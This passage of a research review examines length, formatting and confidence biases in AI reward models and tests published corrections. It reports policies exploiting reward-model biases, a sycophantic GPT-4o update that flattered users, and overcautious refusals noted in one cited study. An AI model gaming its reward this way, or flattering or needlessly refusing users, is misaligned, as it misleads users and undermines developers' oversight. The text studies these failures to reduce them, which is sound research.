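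DIR reduced the correlation to 0.468, the lowest of the methods compared, but most of the original correlation remained. Making the penalty ten times stronger raised accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons from 47.9% to 64.4% but lowered it on Easy ones from 88.9% to 74.9%. Accuracy on RewardBench also dropped sharply, so the team kept the weaker penalty.

The same penalty works for any feature that a developer can mark in each pair. To test it on sycophancy, the team added "Yes, you are right." to 40% of the pairs in a dataset, placing it in the chosen response 70% of the time. On test pairs where the worse response contained the phrase, accuracy was 82.6% for an ordinary model and 88.6% with DIR. This is weak evidence of how well the penalty would reduce sycophancy in ordinary conversations, because a fixed phrase is much easier to mark than real agreement with a user's mistaken claim.

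Shinoda and colleagues instead intervene inside a trained reward model. They look for neurons (individual units in the network) whose activity rises or falls most consistently with one of five features: length, paragraph breaks, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold type. When the model scores a response, they set each of these neurons to its median activity over a set of examples. They change fewer than 2% of the neurons.

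This method avoids the large losses on Easy comparisons that local regression caused, but it also corrects much less. Accuracy on Hard comparisons rose by 1.9 points for GRM and fell by 0.8 for FsfairX. Policies trained with the edited models had higher length-controlled win rates in all four combinations, and higher plain win rates in three. With FsfairX, however, the longer response was still preferred in 63% of the resulting DPO pairs, the same as before, so less length bias in the labels can't explain the gains with FsfairX.

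### What if longer answers really are better?

All these methods assume that true quality is independent of the feature they remove. Huang and colleagues state the assumption precisely: whatever the lengths of two responses, the expected difference in their true quality is zero. If that is false, the average score at a given length includes the average quality at that length:

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid \ell] = \mathbb{E}[q \mid \ell] + b(\ell)$$

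Subtracting this average from a response's score leaves

$$r - \mathbb{E}[r \mid \ell] = q - \mathbb{E}[q \mid \ell]$$

The corrected score then measures how good a response is compared with others of the same length. Because thorough answers tend to be longer, the correction also removes credit for the quality that usually comes with thoroughness.

In the example at the start, suppose half of the trend, 0.1 points per 100 tokens, came from useful content. The right correction for 250 extra tokens would then be 0.25 points, and the longer response would stay ahead by 0.05. Subtracting the full 0.5 would reverse a correct ranking. The scores alone cannot show whether the trend is all bias or partly useful content, because the trend is the same in both cases.

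Mathematics is an extreme case in the opposite direction, where shorter answers are better. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) uses a model's estimate of whether a solution is correct as the reward. The average estimate fell from 0.88 for the shortest tenth of solutions to 0.13 for those at the length limit, but the share of correct solutions also fell, from 0.92 to 0.14, so most of the trend reflected real differences in correctness. Without a correction, the policy's responses became 35% shorter during training, and with the full correction they became 34% longer. Corrections of two intermediate strengths changed the length by -4% and +13%.

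Zhao and colleagues doubt that human preference is entirely independent of length, since people often value detail and sometimes ask for it. Huang and colleagues' method lets the developer subtract part of the trend, or more than all of it. The developer needs evidence from outside the scores to choose the amount. People shown counterfactual pairs by Bharadwaj and colleagues preferred the longer version only about a third of the time, which would justify subtracting more than the full trend. They liked lists about as much as the reward models did, so the right correction for lists would be close to zero. No single amount suits requests for both summaries and essays, so some newer methods let the length correction depend on the question.

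## When does a correction remove something people wanted?

Suppose people compare 100 pairs of responses and choose the longer one in 60. They may like detail, or they may just want a correct answer, which the longer response happens to give more often. In either case, a developer who balances the data by length discards 20 of those 60 pairs.

| | People want detail | People want the correct answer |
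|---|---|---|
| The 60 pairs that the longer response won | Both responses are correct | Only the longer response is correct |
| The 40 pairs that the shorter response won | Both responses are correct | Only the shorter response is correct |
| Longer response's lead when both are correct, before balancing | 0.41 | 0 |
| The same lead after balancing | 0 | 0 |

If people always chose the answer that was correct, the 80 remaining pairs still train a reward model to prefer correct answers, and balancing only loses some data. If people wanted detail, the balanced pairs train the model to rate brief and detailed answers equally, even though people chose the detailed one three times out of five.

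Balancing does more harm when people make mistakes. Suppose they pick the correct response nine times out of ten, and the longer response is correct in 62.5% of pairs. The longer response again wins 60% of the time. Discarding a third of its wins lowers its lead by 0.41, whatever the reason for those wins. People in this example don't care about length, so a reward model that fits the balanced data perfectly scores the longer of two correct responses 0.41 points below the shorter one.

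### What would tell the two cases apart?

A developer can test whether people want detail by looking only at pairs in which both responses are correct. People want detail if the longer response still wins 60% of these pairs, but not if it wins only half. The test needs enough such pairs and a reliable way to judge correctness, and it is impossible if length and quality are perfectly correlated.

Liu and colleagues prove the last point in their paper on RRM. Let $S$ be one response's lead in quality and $A$ its lead in a feature such as length, and let people choose it with probability

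$$\sigma(\beta_S S + \beta_A A)$$

Suppose a response's length $A$ is always half its quality $S$. People who care only about quality, with $\beta_S = 1$ and $\beta_A = 0$, then make the same choices as people who also care about length, with $\beta_S = 0.5$ and $\beta_A = 1$, because $S = 0.5S + A$. Liu and colleagues nevertheless assume that a reward model should ignore $A$. They re-pair responses to train the model as if people cared only about quality, but re-pairing can't show whether that is true.

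High accuracy on held-out pairs also doesn't show whether a correction removed something people wanted. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) notes that a learned reward can achieve high accuracy by using irrelevant features that correlate with the relevant ones.

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) lists three conditions under which preference data would reveal what causes people's choices. The recorded choice must be the one people would make when shown those texts. No unmeasured factor may influence both which texts people see and what they choose. Every relevant kind of text must have some chance of appearing.

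The condition on unmeasured factors concerns the people who score the texts rather than the texts themselves, and it easily fails. In the paper's example, if people write their own prompts, experts may both receive longer, more technical answers and prefer them. A reward model trained on everyone's choices could then apply the experts' preference for length to everyone.

### Would people choose the same way if only length changed?

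Many corrections assume *counterfactual invariance*, which means that the reward should not change if a spurious feature changes and everything else about the response stays the same. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) builds a training method on this assumption. In its causal diagram, length can affect the human label directly, and the paper treats this influence as bias. The diagram would therefore not distinguish someone who chose a response for its detail from someone who was misled by length alone.

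*Beyond Reward Hacking* notes that invariance is hard to learn directly, because developers can rarely turn a response of length 100 into an otherwise identical one of length 50. The method instead makes rewards statistically independent of length, which the paper describes as a necessary condition for invariance. But independence is necessary only if nothing links length to real quality. In the example where people want the correct answer, a reward for correctness alone satisfies invariance. Longer responses still earn higher rewards on average because they are correct more often, so enforcing independence would penalise them for their length.

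The evidence on whether people prefer longer responses is mixed. In the controlled test by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people mostly rejected the longer rewrites, yet Zhao and colleagues observe that people often favour detail. Both can be true, since a rewrite can add words without adding detail. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), an audit of preference data, found that chosen responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones, and that no single feature, including length, explained the choices.

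There is stronger evidence that formatting affects people's choices. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched seven preference datasets for features that predict choices, without deciding in advance which features to look for. They represented each response as a list of numbers and trained a small network to describe the difference between two responses with 32 features, about four of which are active for any pair. A language model then put each feature into words, and the team estimated each feature's effect on the win rate with length held constant.

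In votes from Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, headings, lists and bold type were associated with a win rate 19 points higher. The team cautions that these features may not cause the choices. For example, a model that uses more formatting might also write better answers. But the controlled test also found a preference for lists, so a correction that treats them as irrelevant probably removes something many people want.

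### Reward models that prefer short, wrong answers

Some recent reward models appear to prefer shorter answers, the opposite of the usual length bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B attempt each problem in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 100 times. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then rewrote the correct solutions to be much wordier, averaging 477 words.

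The table shows the percentage of the time that each of five reward models scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. The last column gives the result after the team applied a correction.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Wordy correct solution | Wordy correct solution, after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, an older model | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
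| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |
| Allen Institute for AI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |

A reward model that judged only correctness would do equally well on concise and wordy solutions. DeBERTa could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were of similar length, but it usually picked the correct one when it was longer. The four newer models were all less accurate when the correct solution was wordy, and the Allen Institute's model preferred the wrong answer in almost 44% of those cases.

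Many people would dislike a 477-word solution to a school problem, but few would prefer a wrong one. Fein and colleagues therefore allow reward models to have a preference about length, as long as wordiness alone doesn't make an incorrect answer win.

They attribute the reversal to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for verbosity. That is plausible, but they did not compare the same model trained with and without the curation. Some of the wordy rewrites may also contain new mistakes, which would justify lower scores. The newer models don't penalise length everywhere. On RewardBench 2, the scores of the Llama-based Skywork model still had a rank correlation of 0.27 with length.

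The team's correction takes the average difference between the model's internal representations of wordy and concise correct solutions, then removes that direction from the representation of every response. This reduced DeBERTa's bias toward long answers and three of the newer models' bias against them. The improvement in the fourth newer model was too small to be statistically significant. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

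### Letting the request decide

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that earlier corrections lose accuracy because they treat length the same way for every request. Their method, ALBM (adaptive length bias mitigation), calculates the reward as

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + g(x)\,l(x,y)$$

As in ODIN, $q$ scores quality and $l$ tracks length. But ALBM keeps the length output after training and multiplies it by $g(x)$, a weight the model calculates from the prompt alone. Suppose the longer of two responses scores 0.5 higher on length and 0.2 lower on quality. If the prompt asks for a story and $g$ is 0.8, the longer response's total reward is 0.2 higher. If the prompt asks for a date and $g$ is 0.1, its total reward is 0.15 lower.

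The model learns $g$ from the same preference pairs as the rest of the reward, so nobody has to label prompts as needing long or short answers. ALBM therefore leaves more of the decision about length to the annotators than ODIN does.

The team trained reward models on WebGPT's human comparisons, starting from the language model Vicuna-7B. The table gives each reward model's accuracy in per cent and the correlation between its scores and length.

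| Reward model | All pairs | "Length-sensitive" pairs | "Length-neutral" pairs | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2 | 80.6 | 35.8 | 0.51 |
| Trained on length-balanced pairs | 59.1 | 55.7 | 62.8 | -0.11 |
| ODIN | 57.9 | 54.9 | 61.0 | -0.07 |
| ALBM | 63.2 | 69.5 | 53.5 | -0.02 |

ALBM was the only correction that did not lower overall accuracy, though it beat the ordinary model by just one point. Bu and colleagues sorted pairs by the relative length of the chosen and rejected responses, so the groups in the middle columns reflect which response won rather than what the request called for, despite the columns' names.

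A test on Reddit comments addresses the claim more directly. The team lengthened one response in each pair, shortened the other, and measured how much this affected the reward model's accuracy. Across four subjects, including baking and legal advice, the effect on ALBM matched the correlation between length and human ratings more closely than the effect on ODIN or the ordinary model did. Four subjects are too few to show that the method works for requests in general.

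The advantage was larger in the trained policies. GPT-4o preferred the ALBM policy's answers in 37% of comparisons with the policy trained with the ordinary reward model, preferred the ordinary policy's answers in 28%, and called the rest ties. Against the same ordinary policy, ODIN's policy lost by 28% to 31%, and the policy from length-balanced data lost by 25% to 45%. Relative to the starting model, answers were 15% longer with ALBM, 32% longer with the ordinary reward model, and 37% shorter with length balancing.

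A correction that depends on the request still has the identification problem. If the better of two models also tends to write longer essays, $g$ can learn to reward length in essays whether or not readers want it.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, use requests that state a length. They first found that the request barely affected ordinary reward models' choices. On pairs from OpenAssistant, a dataset with human labels, a model based on Qwen2 1.5B agreed with the human choice 63.9% of the time. It agreed 64.1% of the time with an empty prompt and 64.4% with a randomly chosen one. The chosen response was longer in 59.8% of the pairs, so length alone could account for most of this accuracy.

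The Rc-BT method adds pairs in which the response stays the same and the request changes. In this example, the chosen response has 300 words and the rejected one has 100.

| Response | Request under which it should score higher | Request under which it should score lower |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen, 300 words | The original | The original with a limit of 150 words |
| Rejected, 100 words | The original with a limit of 150 words | The original |

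Both sides of each comparison have the same length, so length alone cannot predict the label, and the reward model has to check it against the request. A rule assigns all these labels. Few users would dispute that a response fits a request less well if it breaks an explicit length limit. It is less obvious that a short response deserves a higher score when the user asked for brevity than when the user didn't specify a length.

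Training needs both kinds of pair. A reward model trained with only the chosen responses can learn that any length limit lowers the score, and one trained with only the rejected responses can learn that any limit raises it. Leaving out either kind reduced accuracy on quality almost to the level of ordinary training.

With both kinds, accuracy on quality rose by 10 to 17 points across six starting models. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it was 55.6% with ordinary training, 60.9% with ODIN and 72.4% with Rc-BT. But the test assumes that changing the length of the responses doesn't change which one people prefer. GPT-4o rewrote every test pair twice, making the chosen response longer in one version and shorter in the other, and the team kept the original human label for both. If someone had chosen a response for its detail and the short version lost that detail, the test could count a reward model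 as wrong for ranking the new pair as that person would.

Policies trained with Rc-BT also did better. In reinforcement learning, their answers were less than half as long as those of policies trained with an ordinary reward model. With the larger of two reward models, they won 49.3% of comparisons with the starting model, up from 40.3%. With DPO on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the win rate rose from 42.5% to 64.3%. Explicit limits give users direct control over length, but when a request states no limit, the developer must still decide how much detail is right.

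### When people want different things

The 60 choices out of 100 could also arise if 60% of people always want the longer answer and 40% always want the shorter one. If only one person judges each pair, the labels look the same as if everyone slightly preferred detail, and the reward model again learns a gap of 0.41. Balancing reduces the gap to zero, which matches neither group's preference.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how common such splits are in two datasets: MultiPref, in which four people judged each pair, and HelpSteer2, in which three to five did. A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed on which response was better, leaving out cases with only ties or slight preferences. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

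Three of the researchers then sorted samples of these pairs by the causes of the disagreement. A pair could be assigned more than one cause, and the table leaves out disagreements over refusals.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
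| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Length and formatting, which designers most often treat as spurious, are among the most common reasons annotators disagree. Sorting the disagreements by cause required judgement, and the researchers agreed with one another only moderately, but the results suggest that many labels that look like noise reflect what individual people want. Errors in a response, which one annotator may overlook or take less seriously than another, played a part in far fewer cases.

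Ordinary reward models score pairs that split annotators much like pairs on which annotators agree. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's combined ratings. The average gap between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 when annotators agreed and 1.34 when some clearly preferred one response and others clearly preferred the other. A policy trained on such scores learns to produce the responses that one side prefers. The team therefore trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each response. These models were better at recognising pairs on which people disagree, and a developer could use them to avoid imposing one side's taste.

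Preferences also conflict between datasets. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users favour jokes and informal language, while annotators in PRISM and in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data dislike them. Refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 points in Chatbot Arena, whereas going along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered it by 14 points in Anthropic's data. A developer who mixes these datasets therefore trains on contradictory judgements, and the proportions of the mixture partly determine which group's preferences the reward model learns.

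### When should a designer overrule the labels?

People's choices are the most direct evidence of what they want, but a hurried rater can miss a wrong number in a long answer. To tell a mistake from a preference, a designer can point out the error and ask again. A rater who missed it will probably switch, while one who values the answer's detail enough to accept the error will not. Labels can also reflect prejudice, such as the inappropriate judgements about groups, races and sexes that Shen and colleagues include among the influences on preference labels. A designer has good reason to correct such labels even if the raters would stand by them.

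Similarly, Chatbot Arena's voters often voted against refusals of harmful requests and in favour of toxic content. Movva and colleagues relabelled such votes, which raised the safety score on RewardBench 2 by 37% without reducing overall performance. The benchmark rewards refusing harmful requests, so some of the gain comes directly from overruling the voters. But a developer can openly defend the change on the grounds that the harm can fall on people who had no vote.

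In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that users in early tests had liked, because it made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

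A small change in weighting can cause such a shift. Suppose the main signal puts a frank answer 1 point ahead of a flattering one, while user ratings put the flattering answer 2 points ahead. If the ratings have 30% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.1, but at 40% the flattering answer wins by 0.2.

OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good before the launch, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the model anyway. It began restoring the earlier version three days after the rollout finished. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and acknowledged that one default personality can't suit all 500 million weekly users.

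The episode shows that a sincere rating of one answer can be a poor guide to what serves the user over time. It doesn't show how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy, because OpenAI had changed several things at once, and each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI concluded that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". It applied its own standard, since its published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy.

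Even a designer with good reason to reduce sycophancy may not be able to do so without side effects. Fein and colleagues tested their five reward models on questions that each could answer correctly without a hint. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred it in 24% to 63% of cases. The researchers then tried the method that had worked for length and removed the internal direction associated with agreement. They could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other losses.

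## Does the trained model behave better after the correction?

A benchmark such as RewardBench tests a reward model on a fixed set of responses. A policy trained with that reward model writes new responses, and training moves it towards whatever scores highest. A correction for length can do well on the benchmark and still make the policy worse, because length tends to correlate with other features, and those correlations can differ between the benchmark's responses and the policy's.

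*Reward Bias Substitution* studies one such failure, *bias substitution*, in which training pressure shifts to a second spurious feature after a developer corrects the first.

### How removing one bias can strengthen another

Suppose a reward model gives length and expressed confidence a weight of 1 each, with both measured in standard deviations. In the starting policy's responses, both features are normally distributed around zero and have a correlation of -0.5. A negative correlation is plausible because hedges add words and lower expressed confidence.

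The best policy under the usual objective multiplies the starting probability of each response by $\exp(r/\tau)$. If the features have the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and the reward gives them the weights $w$, this moves their averages by $\Sigma w/\tau$. With $\tau = 1$, the shifts in length and confidence before the correction are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\ 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

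and after the developer removes the weight on length they are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0\\ 1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.5\\ 1\end{pmatrix}$$

After the correction, responses get shorter, as intended, but the shift towards confidence doubles. The reward for length had limited this shift by favouring long, hedged responses. Testing the corrected reward model would reveal no problem, because its weight on length is zero and its weight on confidence is still 1.

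Correcting for length also changes average confidence, but only if the two features are correlated. Removing a weight of $a$ from length changes average confidence by $-\rho a/\tau$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. If the correlation is +0.5, the correction reduces the shift towards confidence from 1.5 to 1.

Reward models seem to favour confident answers. Fein and colleagues added an expression of uncertainty before correct answers and found that the accuracy of their five reward models fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they were hedged.

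A length correction might also affect sycophancy. *Reward Bias Substitution* analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that a language-model judge classed as endorsing the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model and the post. A reward for brevity might therefore favour endorsement, although this association doesn't show that shortening a response makes it more sycophantic. The models' separate one-word verdicts on the posts had no reliable association with length.

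### A length penalty in training

To look for bias substitution, the team trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small open model, with the Llama-based Skywork-V2 reward model. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt (four here) and makes those with above-average scores more likely. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from each response's score for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times with different random seeds, for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback.

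It then gave the policies two knowledge tests. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, while TriviaQA consists of factual questions that the model answers in its own words. For TriviaQA, the model also had to state how likely its answer was to be right. A third test measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer when a simulated user questioned it.

| Measure | Starting model | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
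|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 = chance) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned when questioned | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

Training without a penalty left accuracy and confidence at about their starting levels, so the penalty caused the later changes. With the 8-point penalty, the policy's average stated confidence was 84%, but only 41% of its answers were right. MMLU accuracy did not reflect this overconfidence, and sycophancy did not clearly change.

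The gap between the policy's confidence and its accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of those 19 points. The other 4 come from higher confidence, which the theory of bias substitution predicts.

The team attributes the change to the penalty discouraging hedging and the reward model already favouring confident answers. It did not test whether the reward for confidence caused the change. It also did not count refusals to answer, which would lower accuracy too, though it considers them an unlikely cause. With four runs at the 8-point penalty, the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy is wide, from 29% to 52%.

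The 8-point penalty may also have been too strong. Training without a penalty lengthened responses by 12 tokens. The 4-point penalty brought them back to roughly their starting length, and the changes in accuracy and confidence at that setting were too small to distinguish from chance. Clear harm appeared only when responses became 22 tokens shorter than the starting model's. The team chose the penalties in advance and did not fit them to the reward model's length bias, so the experiment doesn't show what a correction of the right size would do.

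The trained model could also exploit other features. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 study by Miao and colleagues that applied a similar length penalty to three other models. GPT-4's ratings of the penalised policies still declined late in training. The remaining problem was overcautious refusal, which the study illustrated with examples but did not measure. A separate audit of the Skywork reward model used in the GRPO experiment tested 17 features. The reward model rewarded 10 that a language-model judge marked down, including triple spaces between words and invented quotations from a named official.

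### Does the result carry over to edited data?

The experiment subtracted a penalty from the reward and did not change the preference pairs. Reweighting the pairs can in principle have the same effect, so balancing them by length could cause the same shift towards confidence.

In practice, editing the data usually changes several weights at once. For example, re-pairing responses across prompts balances confident wording as well as length, which might leave the policy less of a second bias to exploit. Rewriting responses to change only their length is closer to the two-feature example, because it does nothing to lower the weight on confident wording. The rewrites could also introduce a new bias if they change tone along with length.

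The closest evidence for edited data comes from a reward model, not a trained policy. Wang, Donoway and Murfet's reweighting made their reward model less reliable at preferring helpful answers to needless refusals. It is unknown whether a policy trained with that model would refuse more often.

### Two published corrections, tested again

The team also re-tested two published length corrections on five reward models. Huang and colleagues' method uses local regression to estimate how scores change with length, then subtracts that trend. Fein and colleagues' method, which three members of the team helped develop, removes the direction associated with wordiness from the model's internal representation.

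Llama 3.2 1B Instruct generated 64 responses to each prompt, and the team selected the one each reward model scored highest, with and without the corrections. The team fitted the corrections on a separate set of prompts and tested them on 512 prompts from AlpacaEval and 807 from the maths collection GSM8K.

Across all AlpacaEval responses together, local regression reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037, almost eliminating the bias by that measure. The result was different among responses to the same prompt, which are the only ones best-of-64 compares.

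The table shows correlations within prompts on AlpacaEval. A negative value means that the model favours shorter responses.

| Reward model | Uncorrected | Local regression | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 |
| Allen Institute for AI, Llama 3.1 8B | -0.061 | -0.099 | -0.011 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.134 | -0.065 | 0.087 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 0.065 | -0.138 | 0.032 |
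| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.088 | -0.228 | 0.041 |

After local regression, all four newer models favoured shorter responses to the same prompt, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before. On GSM8K, the same method left all five models favouring longer solutions, and the four newer ones relied on length more than they had originally.

The fitted trend explains the reversal. For the newer models, longer GSM8K solutions must have scored lower across the whole set of problems, so the correction added credit for length. Harder problems probably lead to both longer solutions and more mistakes, so removing that trend rewards the longer of two solutions to the same problem.

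The corrections had a small effect on the chosen responses. The next table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval of responses chosen with each correction against those chosen with the uncorrected model.

| Reward model | Local regression | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen Institute for AI, Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 50.1% | 51.5% |
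| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Local regression made the choices significantly worse with two reward models and slightly better with two others. It also lowered the Allen Institute model's accuracy on GSM8K from 71.5% to 67.9%, but changed the other four models' accuracy by at most 0.6 points. Removing the internal direction helped on AlpacaEval with every model except the Allen Institute's. On GSM8K, it raised DeBERTa's accuracy by 3.6 points and hardly affected the rest.

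These re-tests tracked only length, so they show that corrections can fail but not that one bias replaced another. The team used only one setting for local regression, and a weaker correction might have done better. A developer could have noticed the problem without training a policy by calculating the correlation within prompts.

### What no fixed test can show

A better choice of statistic helps, but *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no statistic calculated from a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that will shift the bias or reduce quality in training. This is true even if the tester has the reward model's scores before and after the correction, measurements of every relevant feature, and the true quality of each response.

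The proof keeps the test, the reward model and the correction the same and changes only the starting policy. The table uses a variant of the proof's example. The reward model weights length, confidence and true quality at 1 each, the developer removes the weight on length, and $\tau$ is again 1. The correlations are those in the starting policy's own responses.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
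|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| -0.5 | -0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better quality, but more of the second bias |
| -0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | -0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | -0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every test result is identical in the four rows because the test uses the same responses each time. The paper defines overcorrection by the loss of quality and does not account for how much people like longer responses.

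Its broad definition of bias substitution covers any change in the average of a second spurious feature, provided that quality does not improve. In the proof's original example, length and confidence are positively correlated, so the policy becomes less confident after the correction. Many developers would welcome that change, but it still counts as substitution.

The theorem concerns tests whose responses are not sampled from the starting policy. If developers sample the responses from the starting policy and know $\tau$, they can weight each response by $\exp(r/\tau)$ to estimate the effect of training without training the model. This estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the starting policy rarely produces.

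A reward model's score on a fixed test can still partly predict the quality of the policy trained with it. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment by Wen and colleagues with ten reward models trained on data with different amounts of label noise. The models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of responses chosen by best-of-N and 0.61 with the quality of policies trained by PPO, as judged by other reward models.

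Tests that only check rankings also don't measure the spread of the scores. If a correction halves every score, the ranking stays the same, but the policy trains as if the developer had doubled $\tau$. In the two-feature example, every shift would then shrink by half, including the improvement in quality. Responses may therefore become shorter just because training is weaker.

A companion theorem states which measurements are enough to identify the outcome of a correction. The tester compares a policy trained with the original reward to one trained with the corrected reward, and measures the change in average true quality and in each of the other spurious features. The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, but developers can use it to decide what to measure. It also applies to edited data, because it considers only the two trained policies. The impossibility proof covers corrections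 to the score, and the team expects, but does not prove, that it extends to edited data.

True quality is the hardest part to measure. TriviaQA has correct answers, but to measure helpfulness or tone, people would need to compare the two policies' responses, so the evaluation would depend on human judgement again, even after the designer's correction. The designer also has to decide which other features are spurious. For example, a rise in confidence is not purely a fault if people value confident answers for their own sake.

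### Thirty methods and a checklist

The team applied this standard to 30 published studies of methods for reducing bias in preference training. None reported enough evidence to establish a clean success.

| Evidence about trained policies or selected responses | Studies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 | Length balancing, local regression |
| Quality improved, but other features were not fully tracked | 12 | RRM, CROME, ODIN |
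| No separate measurement of the correction's effect on quality | 13 | DIR, SamPO |

The first row includes any study that had a bad result in even one setting, as RLCD did for length balancing. Local regression and the removal of internal directions are in that row only because of the re-tests.

Methods are in the other two rows because evidence is missing, not because they failed. RRM tracked response length in the trained policies, and CROME tracked length and refusals. None of the 30 studies measured the confidence that trained policies expressed.

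Correcting several biases together leaves fewer features for the policy to exploit instead. Li and colleagues designed DIR to do this because reward models have many biases and earlier methods often addressed only one. The developer still has to check whether the trained policy has substituted one bias for another, and can rule this out only among the features measured.

The paper's recommendations amount to the following checklist.

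| Check | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Run best-of-N or a short training run with the original and the corrected reward, and have an independent judge compare the results | The correction makes responses worse |
| Measure other features of those responses, at least length, confidence and sycophancy | Bias substitution |
| Calculate correlations within prompts | The correction works only across prompts |
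| Report the spread of scores before and after | The correction weakens or strengthens training as a whole |
| Repeat with a starting policy from a different model family | The benefit depends on one starting policy |
| Fit the correction on data from different labellers, such as people and language models | The result depends on who supplied the labels |
| If quality falls, try weaker versions of the correction | The correction was too strong, or it removed something useful |

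For the last check, a developer might subtract a quarter, a half and three quarters of the estimated bias. If one of these partial corrections improves on the original reward, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried information about quality that the correction removed.

The GRPO experiment does not meet the whole checklist, since it used only one starting policy, one reward model and one set of prompts. The accuracy and confidence results also depend on a single language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to grade the TriviaQA answers.

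The team acknowledges two limits of the theory. The theory covers only averages, so it would miss a policy that becomes overconfident on some questions and equally underconfident on others. It also assumes that each feature is either spurious or relevant, but length can reflect both padding and useful detail.

No one appears to have published a reply to the paper or an independent replication. The most useful next experiment for data augmentation would be to train policies on original and edited preference pairs, have people compare the responses, and track confidence and sycophancy.
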